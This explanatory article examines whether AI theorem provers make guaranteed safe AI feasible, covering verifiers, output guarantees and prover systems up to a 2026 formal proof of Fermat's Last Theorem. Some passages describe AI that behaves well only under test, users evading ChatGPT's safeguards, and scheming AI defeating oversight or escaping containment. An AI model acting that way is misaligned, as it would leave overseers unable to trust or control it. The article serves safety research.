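# Does progress in AI theorem proving make guaranteed safe AI feasible?

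## What is guaranteed safe AI, and why does it depend on cheap proofs?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making powerful AI systems safe by mathematical argument rather than testing alone. They would let a developer deploy an AI system only with a guarantee, which outsiders can check, that it meets a stated safety condition in a stated model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and common framework. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has built a research programme on that framework. The paper's seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. Several of them had been working separately on similar ideas and noticed the overlap at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, according to co-author Ben Goldhaber in *Guaranteed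 Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

The strongest guarantees are proofs that a computer can check step by step. Writing such proofs has always taken a great deal of skilled labour, and the proposals relied on the assumption that AI would greatly reduce it. AI has since gone a long way towards doing this in mathematics. How much that helps depends on how much of the difficulty is in writing proofs rather than in describing the world and defining what counts as safe.

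Developers today rely mostly on tests. Before releasing a model, they have people and programs attack it, which is called red-teaming, and fix the flaws this exposes. Dalrymple and colleagues object that tests can expose failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test might behave well only when tested, and widespread use of powerful AI would create situations that no one had tested. They want AI engineering to develop as bridge-building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

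### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification uses the terms of that model to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces the guarantee.

Guaranteed safe AI includes a world model because most of what people want from safety concerns outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only establish how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a program never displays a stored password. Checking that no patient comes to harm also requires a description of how a prescription affects patients. The world model doesn't have to be inside the AI, and Nora Ammann, another co-author, advised listeners of The Cognitive Revolution to think of the two as separate.

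The world model must contain far more for some tasks than for others. In one of the paper's examples, an AI translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that the two programs behave alike and that the Rust version lack certain classes of security hole, so the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another example, an AI proposes interventions to stabilise the climate, and the world model has to cover climate dynamics.

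Every guarantee is relative to its world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in that model weaken it. If a proof covers n steps of operation and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37%, even with a flawless proof. With an ε of one in a million, it rises to 99.9%.

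The paper grades world models and specifications from weak to strong, and does the same for verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable between systems |
| 3 | Tests that a program generates at random from templates |
| 4 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
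| 5 | The same, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined, searching first where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

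Benchmarks and red-teaming sit at levels 1 to 4. The authors hold that strong guarantees start at level 8. A level 7 search would cover everything given infinite time, but it gives no information about what it has missed after any finite time. In a footnote, they judge level 9 sufficient, without requiring level 10, where the guarantee is a formal proof. People don't need to understand a long proof if they can understand the short program that checks it.

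### Guarantees about a system and guarantees about its output

Dalrymple and colleagues write of a proof that "the AI system (or its output)" satisfies the specification. The parenthesis covers a large difference.

A system guarantee means that the AI's behaviour stays within the specification whatever input it receives. For a large language model, this would be a theorem about billions of numerical weights. An output guarantee covers one thing the AI has made, such as a program, a design or a plan. The AI itself may be untrustworthy and opaque, because it stays contained and nothing it makes is released until the verifier has approved it. Older schemes for "boxing" a powerful AI limited the channels through which it could act, while here the verifier checks whatever comes through the channel.

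Much of the hope rests on output guarantees. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the most ambitious statement of the idea before the 2024 framework, Tegmark and Omohundro expected neural networks to discover algorithms and write them out as ordinary code with proofs attached. The powerful programs that people finally deploy would be this code rather than neural networks, since the insides of language models "appear far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of projects for carrying out the plan, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that an AI that cannot supply the proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

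With an output guarantee, a valid proof that a program meets its specification is valid whether an honest AI or a scheming one wrote it. But every program, design and plan needs its own proof, whereas a system guarantee needs only one proof for each version of the system. If each proof takes a specialist a year, very few outputs will be approved, and people in a hurry will find a way around the check. Output guarantees are therefore workable only if proofs take little time and work to produce.

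### Formal proof, and why checking is easy

A formal proof is a proof written so that a computer can check every step against fixed rules of logic. People write such proofs in proof assistants, programs such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. This is a complete theorem in Lean, about the speed of a vehicle:

```
theorem below_danger (speed limit danger : Nat)
    (h1 : speed ≤ limit)
    (h2 : limit < danger) :
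    speed < danger :=
  Nat.lt_of_le_of_lt h1 h2
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three natural numbers (`Nat`): the vehicle's speed, its speed limit, and the speed at which danger begins. The second line assumes that the speed is at most the limit, and labels this `h1`. The third assumes, as `h2`, that the limit is lower than the danger speed. The fourth states the claim to be proved, that the speed is lower than the danger speed. The last line proves it by applying a fact from Lean's library (if a is at most b, and b is less than c, then a is less than c) to `h1` and `h2`.

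The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, makes the final check that the library fact, applied to these two assumptions, gives exactly the claim. Swapping `h1` and `h2` in the last line causes an error. But the kernel doesn't check anything about the actual vehicle. If the speedometer reads low, the theorem is still true, but the passengers are in danger. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), formal proofs give assurance that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

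In this example the statement is longer than the proof. In serious work the proof is usually longer, and a statement of a few lines can require thousands of lines of proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford essay on using Lean to oversee AI, therefore divides the work between a person, who reads the short statement and decides whether it is the right one to prove, and the formal system, which checks the long proof.

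Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking one. Suppose that a proof has 40 steps, with two choices at each step. There are then 2⁴⁰ candidates, about 1.1 trillion, and perhaps only one is right. A checker that receives the right one only has to go through its 40 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, an older proof system, for which a 300-line Python program can check a proof in time proportional to its length. AI could help with the search by guessing a correct halfway point, which would leave two searches of 20 steps each, with about two million candidates in all. Human mathematicians constantly make such guesses, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to learn to make them.

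This gap lets an untrusted AI do the proving. Its reasoning may be wrong, deceptive, or beyond anyone's understanding, but a bad proof will still fail the check. The AI must not supply the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would also keep humans in charge of the specification, with AI assistance.

### The bet on AI provers

In 2023, people did most of the work of searching for proofs. Programmers had produced a complete proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, in an effort that Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan". In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that proving even simple properties of software imposed "a very high burden" because it took highly specialised labour.

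Both papers rely on AI to lift this burden. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in September 2023 that their approach would "soon be technically feasible", and suspected that automated theorem proving was in a "pre-revolution stage", as other fields of AI had been around 2014. They had some evidence, since an OpenAI model had proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems automatically in 2020 and a Meta model had proved 82.6% in 2022. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) predicted that formal verification would "get revolutionized by AI".

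The 2024 paper explained how this might happen. Language models would translate the existing literature of mathematics and computer science into formal statements, a prover would try to prove them, and each success would become training data for both the translator and the prover. The paper argued that such an AI could reach near-expert skill without becoming dangerous, because it would interact with little besides a theorem prover. According to the paper, a full system "may be realizable in the coming years". By August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro were reporting that many researchers expected theorem proving at the level of human PhDs in "about two years". They thought it might also become possible in that time to turn a list of requirements into a verified industrial control system in an afternoon.

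Sceptics thought this too slow, too resource-intensive or beside the point. Some doubts predated the bet. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suspicion that a provably safe general AI would need "infeasibly much computational resources". In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, one commenter was confident that the programme would take at least "a 5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI assistance. Another judged that demanding proofs for every potentially dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, liked the idea of verified software but did not believe it could match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro had also proposed that DNA synthesis machines should make only what they can prove safe for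 humans, which he said would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, also bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it cannot be picked. To win, Goldhaber needed a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock then had to survive a year of expert attempts to pick it. Goldhaber later put his own chances below 10% because no relevant physical project had begun.

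Little of this scepticism was about whether AI would learn to prove theorems. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, one of the two most substantial critiques, accepted that there was "good evidence" AI would help with that part. He objected that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling the world and specifying harm, and that AI would transform those tasks only once it was superintelligent, which would be "too late". The estimate of a Manhattan project is more vulnerable to easier proofs, because it is an estimate of labour. Omohundro replied that AIs would do most of that labour. The response to him accepted this but said that progress would still be limited by the habits of programmers and the slow replacement of physical infrastructure. So even complete success in theorem proving would settle only the objection on which the two sides were closest,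 and the main objections of 2024 would remain.

### Difficulty worlds

Whether anyone needs proofs depends on how hard it will be to align advanced AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue what people intend, and nobody knows how hard that will be. One way to plan despite this uncertainty is to set out several "difficulty worlds", which are hypotheses about how hard alignment is, and ask which safety methods would matter in each.

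Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of scenario for how hard AI safety could be. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as training a model on human ratings of its answers are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI. The company added that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

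Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divides the range more finely and names most levels after the technique that would be enough at that level. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI alignment* (2024), groups the levels into three bands.

| Difficulty world | Martin's levels | What would be sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–3 | Ordinary training, with feedback from people or from other AI models |
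| Moderate | 4–7 | Oversight of work that people cannot judge unaided, AI help with alignment research, tools for reading a model's internals, experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| Hard | 8–10 | Theory worked out in advance, a replacement for deep learning, or (at level 10) nothing |

The hard band covers more than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario. At levels 8 and 9, a solution exists, but nobody can find it by safe trial and error.

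Martin's table does not mention formal verification, so its place on the scale has to be inferred. People usually put it towards the hard end. In an easy world, tests and quick repairs give adequate assurance for far less money. Further up the scale, tests provide weaker evidence, and according to the follow-up, even long, realistic simulations combined with inspection of a model's internals may give false security. A proof about an output is still useful there because it doesn't depend on the good faith of the AI that wrote it. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) similarly describes the approach as meant for AI that may no longer be "safe to interact with directly", because it could model and exploit human psychology.

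Output guarantees fit less well at the very top of Martin's scale, because checking an AI's outputs works only if the AI can't bypass the check. At level 7, AI systems routinely defeat oversight but people can still contain them. From level 8 onwards, Martin assumes that people can't. Output guarantees therefore fit best at the upper edge of the moderate band. Beyond that, they help only if the containment is nearly unbreakable, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs for the hardware too, including chips that physically can't run a program unless it comes with a proof.

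## How did AI learn to write formal proofs at olympiad level?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, but people had written comparatively little mathematics in Lean or any other formal language. Models trained on ordinary mathematical prose, which was plentiful, produced plausible steps that were wrong. In 2024 and 2025 several companies got round this shortage with prover models, which are AI models trained specially to write formal proofs. These models produced much of their own training material, as the 2024 framework paper had proposed. Each proof that passed Lean's check was used for further training.

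Developers measured progress on competition problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils, sets six problems worth seven points each over two 4.5-hour sessions. The benchmark miniF2F has 488 problems, mostly at the level of school contests, with half of them reserved for testing. PutnamBench has about 660 problems from the Putnam competition, a harder contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Both benchmarks provide problems already written in Lean, and a prover solves one only by supplying a complete proof that Lean accepts.

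### Propose, check, repair

Suppose that a prover has to show that 2ab is never more than a² + b², for any real numbers a and b. It might begin with a one-line proof:

```
theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) :
    2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  linarith
```

The last line is a tactic, a command that makes Lean construct part of a proof automatically. This one works by scaling and adding inequalities that are already available. Here there are none, so Lean returns an error. The error goes back to the model, which tries adding a stepping stone, that (a − b)² is never negative:

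```
theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) :
    2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by
    sorry
  nlinarith [h]
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It lets the model check whether the stepping stone `h` is enough to prove the theorem before trying to prove `h` itself. Here it is enough, because `h` expands to 0 ≤ a² − 2ab + b², and Lean now only warns that a gap remains. Filling that gap is a smaller problem than the original theorem, because Mathlib, Lean's main community library of definitions and proved theorems, already contains the fact that squares are never negative. The model replaces `sorry` with `exact sq_nonneg (a - b)`, which completes the proof.

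*MechMath* (2026) applies the same procedure to much longer proofs. When Lean rejects parts of a proof, a program replaces each faulty block with `sorry`, gives the prover that block as a separate problem, and puts the finished pieces back. The system proved a 2025 olympiad problem this way, adding two intermediate steps that its informal plan had skipped.

### A reward that needs no judge

The provers of 2024 and 2025 also learned from this loop, through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts, is rewarded for the good ones, and adjusts to make similar attempts more likely. The hard part is usually deciding which attempts are good. In chess the rules determine who won, but for a proof in English, a person or another model has to read every step. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a prover from the start-up Harmonic, reports that checking a complicated proof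 of this kind can be almost as hard for a person as creating it.

Lean's kernel automatically checks proofs in algebra, calculus and number theory alike. It is also small enough to inspect. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, puts it at about 8,000 lines of C++ in *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), and other programmers have written independent kernels that can recheck its results. A fluent but wrong argument might persuade a human or AI judge, and a model that trains against such a judge may learn to be persuasive rather than correct. A kernel checks only the logic. It also needs no answer key, so a developer can train a prover on millions of problems that nobody has solved. Checking software can still have loopholes, so Lean's developers now offer a stricter judging program for proofs from untrusted sources.

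The signal is crude, however, because a proof with one small gap earns the same zero as nonsense. The model also learns nothing from problems that it never solves or always solves, so developers have to keep supplying problems of medium difficulty. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dropped any problem that its prover solved more than a quarter of the time, as ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover* (2025) explains. For problems that were too hard, it had a model write easier variants.

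### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the core of the first AI system to reach medal standard at the olympiad. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) presents it as a descendant of AlphaZero, the algorithm the company had used to master chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof treats proving as a game too. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a proof step in Lean, and the game ends when nothing remains. A language model suggests moves, Lean carries them out, and the program searches the resulting tree of positions for a path to a complete proof.

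The training problems came from autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of the company's Gemini model translated about a million problems. One problem can yield many translations, and Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) puts the total at 80 million statements. A mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could learn from it by proving or disproving it.

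For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest itself, spending a few days adapting its general-purpose prover to each one. It generated up to millions of variations of the problem and learned from the ones it could prove or disprove, until it had a full solution to the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. Its companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Comparing that score with those of human medallists slightly overstates the systems' performance, because they took up to three days on some problems and people had translated the problems into Lean for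 them.

Some olympiad problems, such as "find all functions such that…", ask for an answer as well as a proof, but a formal statement has to contain the answer already. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat, the team had an ordinary Gemini model with access to Python produce hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was always among them. Even in 2024, the specialised prover relied on a general-purpose model for part of the mathematics.

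### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the use of subgoals

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, a larger role. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) observed that such models could plan a proof but struggled to write a whole one in Lean. They had DeepSeek-V3 think through each theorem in ordinary language and then write a Lean outline made up of intermediate claims, or subgoals, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. A much smaller prover, with seven billion parameters, then tried to prove the subgoals in order and could use earlier ones when proving later ones. Once it had proved them all, a program combined their proofs into a proof of the original theorem.

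The most useful theorems for training were those that the small prover could not prove all at once but could prove in parts. The team combined the proofs of the parts into a full proof and paired it with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about how to divide the theorem. This produced only a few hundred examples, but they were enough to begin training a 671-billion-parameter model to plan and prove together. The parts also served as easier practice problems.

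Reinforcement learning came next. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for each that it rejected. The algorithm compares the 32 proofs of a theorem with one another, so the model learns nothing from a theorem if all of them succeed or all fail. Early in training, the model often planned one set of lemmas (intermediate results) and then wrote a proof with a different structure. The team added a penalty for this, which improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

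DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems but only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, about 7%. That was still far more than the eight solved by the best earlier prover in the team's comparison. Formal proof still lagged a little behind informal reasoning. On 15 problems from a US school contest, DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to eight, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved only six, even though it was given the answers.

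### What repeated attempts can and cannot do

The model got its 88.9% with up to 8,192 tries at each problem. If each try independently has probability p of proving a theorem, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per try | After 32 tries | After 1,024 tries | After 8,192 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
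| 1% | 27.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 64.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 7.9% |

A prover that succeeds once in a thousand tries can still be useful if a kernel checks every attempt, because it will almost certainly find a proof eventually. A kernel can't check proofs written in ordinary language, so someone has to pick out the correct one. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports that three leading models, working in ordinary language, scored between 21% and 38% on the 2025 olympiad when graded on the best of 32 candidate solutions. The same models solved five of the six problems when the researchers had them check and revise their work repeatedly.

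The formula applies to a single problem and is misleading when applied to a benchmark average. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 61.9% of miniF2F with one try per problem. If its chance had been the same on every problem, it would have solved over 99% with five tries. It actually solved 82.4% with 32 tries, 86.6% with 1,024 and 88.9% with 8,192. Most of the problems were easy for the model, but it had almost no chance on the rest. Going from 32 tries to 8,192 took 256 times as much computation and solved about 16 more of the 244 problems.

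Dividing a proof into lemmas uses computation more efficiently than attempting the whole proof at once. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds only if all ten are right, which happens once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the model can keep each lemma as soon as Lean accepts it, it needs about two attempts per lemma, or 20 short attempts in all. This helps only if the theorem follows from the lemmas.

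With repair, each attempt starts from the errors of the last. ByteDance's prover needed 8,192 separate attempts to prove one problem from the 2022 olympiad. When it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages, it needed between 64 and 256 attempts, counting every revision. The average gain can be much smaller. *Goedel-Prover-V2* raised its miniF2F score only from 88.1% to 90.4% by adding self-correction, though the benchmark had few unsolved problems left.

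### Seed-Prover and Aristotle at the 2025 olympiad

By July 2025 two companies had built provers around these ideas and entered them in the olympiad. ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes whole proofs, but it has to state and prove useful lemmas before starting the main theorem. Each lemma is a separate piece of Lean code, so the system can store the ones Lean accepts and combine lemmas from different attempts.

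On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts by generating about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of work it has proved several thousand facts, and it passes a few hundred of the highest-ranked ones to the final attempt. According to ByteDance, the facts that were hardest to prove often turned out to be crucial. This exploration helps when the model has no plan for solving the problem, whereas DeepSeek's method needs a plan before it can start.

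Seed-Prover and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems by the organisers' deadline and a fifth afterwards. The geometry problem took two seconds. Seed-Prover also scored 99.6% on miniF2F, leaving almost no room for improvement on that benchmark. On PutnamBench, it solved 331 of 657 problems.

Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five of the six problems. Like AlphaProof, it searches step by step, but a second component supplies the search with lemmas. That component writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs, translates their statements into Lean, and corrects the translations that produce errors. The search then tries to prove every lemma. If the main theorem is still unproved, the system labels each lemma as proved or unproved and writes a new list, on the assumption that either the strategy was wrong or the steps were too large.

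A single proof step can split a problem into several cases, all of which need proofs. Aristotle's search picks the step that looks most promising and works on the hardest resulting case first, so that a hopeless attempt fails early. It also tries to disprove each claim, and if it succeeds, it can abandon that claim. Between rounds, Harmonic retrained the model on its own attempts at the problem.

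One of Aristotle's informal proofs contained an error that a human marker might miss. It used "decreasing" to describe sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point, and drew a conclusion that held for only some of them. The argument could not pass Lean's checks in that form, but Aristotle kept the main idea and filled the logical gap while formalizing it.

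Google DeepMind and OpenAI also solved five problems that summer, with models that wrote their solutions in ordinary language for human judges to mark. Working in Lean therefore gave no advantage in solving the 2025 olympiad problems. But the choice between Lean and ordinary language matters a great deal for guaranteed safe AI, because an output guarantee can't rest on a proof that only an expert panel can check.

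Some less publicised results from that year are closer to what a safety proof would require, because a specification for a real system comes with its own definitions, which are new to the prover. ByteDance tested Seed-Prover on MiniCTX-v2, a set of problems from working formalization projects that depend on unfamiliar definitions, and it solved 81.8%. OpenAI's general-purpose model o4-mini had solved 44.3%. Aristotle attempted exercises from several chapters of a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, which defines basic notions such as the integers in its own way. It proved all but four of the exercises and showed by counterexample that those four were false as written.

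### The Putnam exam of December 2025

Axiom Math, another start-up, entered its AxiomProver for the Putnam exam on 6 December 2025 and received the problems from an official proctor as each part began. The system solved eight of the twelve problems within the exam time and the other four in the following days, according to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). In April 2025, the best prover had solved about one in fourteen Putnam problems.

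The formal proofs are much longer than what a person would write. For a problem about counting the ways to arrange a list of numbers, Axiom Math's mathematicians and AxiomProver used the same idea, which takes a couple of paragraphs to explain in English. AxiomProver took 518 minutes to produce the formal proof, which has 2,054 lines. In a calculus problem, proving the simple fact that a quantity is positive took more than 60 lines. The figures in the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* add up to nearly 12,000 lines and about 105 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for the twelve problems.

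AxiomProver also solved a number theory problem that almost nobody at the company could solve. The mathematicians recognised the right theory but could not finish the argument, while AxiomProver completed a proof by a laborious route that they called clumsy. The company admits that it cannot explain well what makes a problem hard for a machine, and nobody could have predicted which of these problems would be easy for AxiomProver from how hard they were for people. This limits what contest scores can predict about other kinds of proof.

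### The benchmarks since then

| Prover | Reported | miniF2F (test half) | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 49 of 658 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | by July 2025 | 90.4% | 86 of 657 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% | 331 of 657 |
| Aleph | November 2025 | – | 500 of 660 |

The last entry is from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*. Its developers had trained Aleph to prove properties of computer code and were surprised by how well it did on competition mathematics. In a later run it found 15 PutnamBench problems whose Lean statements did not match the original English, so a correct proof of any of those statements would have proved something other than the intended problem. People at the company checked the corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. Researchers had been using PutnamBench for more than a year by then.

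AI reached a perfect score at the olympiad in July 2026, up from a best of 35 out of 42 a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits a large language model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026), also credits a Huawei model.

Olympiad and Putnam problems now do little to distinguish strong provers, and they were always a narrow test because their setters make sure that solving them requires no particular research paper. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the report on ByteDance's next system, gives this as the reason provers do better in contests than in research. New mathematics usually draws on many earlier papers, so a prover would have to find the relevant ones, reason from them, and formalize them along with its own result. In December 2025 ByteDance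 judged that its system could not yet contribute to mathematics as human experts do.

Other provers were soon doing some of this. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that by May 2026 five journals had accepted papers with proofs by AxiomProver, alongside articles written by people. According to Axiom Math, in October 2026 the system formalized a new number theory theorem that the company's team had proved, and the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used the theorem in his own proof the next day. Lean's developers have also set up a harder public benchmark, the Lean AI formalization leaderboard. They wanted problems that are mostly solved in the literature but that public models would mostly fail to formalize when the benchmark opened. AxiomProver ranks first on it.

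## What changed in 2026, when general-purpose models began writing proofs?

The provers of 2024 and 2025 were specialised models that relied on ordinary language models for planning and translation. In 2026, general-purpose models, the kind people also use for programming, became good enough at Lean to write the proofs as well. They work as agents that can each read a paper, search Mathlib, write a file, run Lean on it and keep working on the errors for hours. Like the specialised provers, they propose, check and repair proofs, but they also choose the lemmas, write missing definitions and divide the work among themselves.

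Within months, ordinary mathematicians were using models to formalize their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) recalls that in February 2026 it was "far from trivial" to have a model formalize a research paper, and the resulting code was very poor. Within a month, he and a colleague had formalized two of their papers in Lean. By November, more than a dozen people in their field had done the same, and one who had never used Lean before March had produced several million lines of code. Taylor thinks he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but he found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that a model had formalized his papers correctly.

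The projects also grew quickly. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, compares them with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, his own theorem about packing spheres in three dimensions. That proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2025, the start-up Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, but people had to step in whenever its AI got stuck. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported that AI had written 130,000 lines in two weeks, formalizing large parts of a topology textbook. In March, Math Inc. finished formalizing the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to 200,000. In May, a group at Meta formalized large parts of 26 textbooks.

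### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof, published in 1995, was the first correct one. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize a proof. The project is funded until 2029, and its goal for that period is only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s.

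Wiles starts by supposing that a counterexample exists. Its three numbers would then define an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, with very odd properties. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, showed that every curve of the relevant type corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. An earlier theorem by Kenneth Ribet implies that this curve would then correspond to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, so there is no counterexample. Each step depends on a lot of other mathematics, much of which Mathlib lacked.

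The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University lab whose members built the platform Anthropic used next. About 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

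### How Prove2Me divides the work

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform of the same name, which keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof. An agent posts a statement with `sorry` where the proof would go, and after that nobody can edit the statement. Any agent can then submit a proof or a disproof. A proof may rely on other statements on the platform, including unproved ones, in which case it is called a proof-sketch.

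One of the paper's examples concerns a cube in n dimensions, which has 2ⁿ corners. If someone marks more than half of the corners, at least one marked corner must have √n or more marked neighbours. Hao Huang proved this in 2019. His proof attaches a matrix, a square table of numbers, to the cube and studies its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. The proof-sketch relies on four statements:

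- Half of the matrix's eigenvalues equal √n.
- Deleting the rows and columns of the unmarked corners leaves a matrix whose eigenvalues interlace with the old ones, so its largest is still at least √n.
- Some row of the smaller matrix has at least as many non-zero entries as its largest eigenvalue.
- The non-zero entries in a row show which corners are neighbours.

Lean can check that the theorem follows from these four statements before anyone has proved them. Four agents can then each work on one without downloading the rest of the project, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once all four statements are proved. Agents can also disprove a false statement. In this project, one agent built a proof-sketch on a statement that lacked a boundary condition. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first replaced it with a corrected version that completed that branch of the proof.

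In the Fermat project, the links between statements formed a graph with Fermat's theorem at the top and unproved statements at the edges. The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, but an agent that had lost track of the project could use the graph to work out where it stood.

Keeping statements and proofs in separate files also saved a lot of computing. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Chen and colleagues report that large teams of agents wait in a single queue to merge their changes. On Prove2Me, an agent compiles its proof against the statements it relies on, without their proofs, so rewriting one proof doesn't require recompiling the others.

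The platform's third contribution was search. Every statement comes with a plain-language description, and agents have instructions to search these descriptions before posting anything new. An agent that needs a fact about elliptic curves can therefore find it without guessing the name another agent gave it.

### The eleven days

The run lasted from 7 August to the evening of 17 August. It produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents ran on an internal general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion output tokens, which Anthropic calls intensive.

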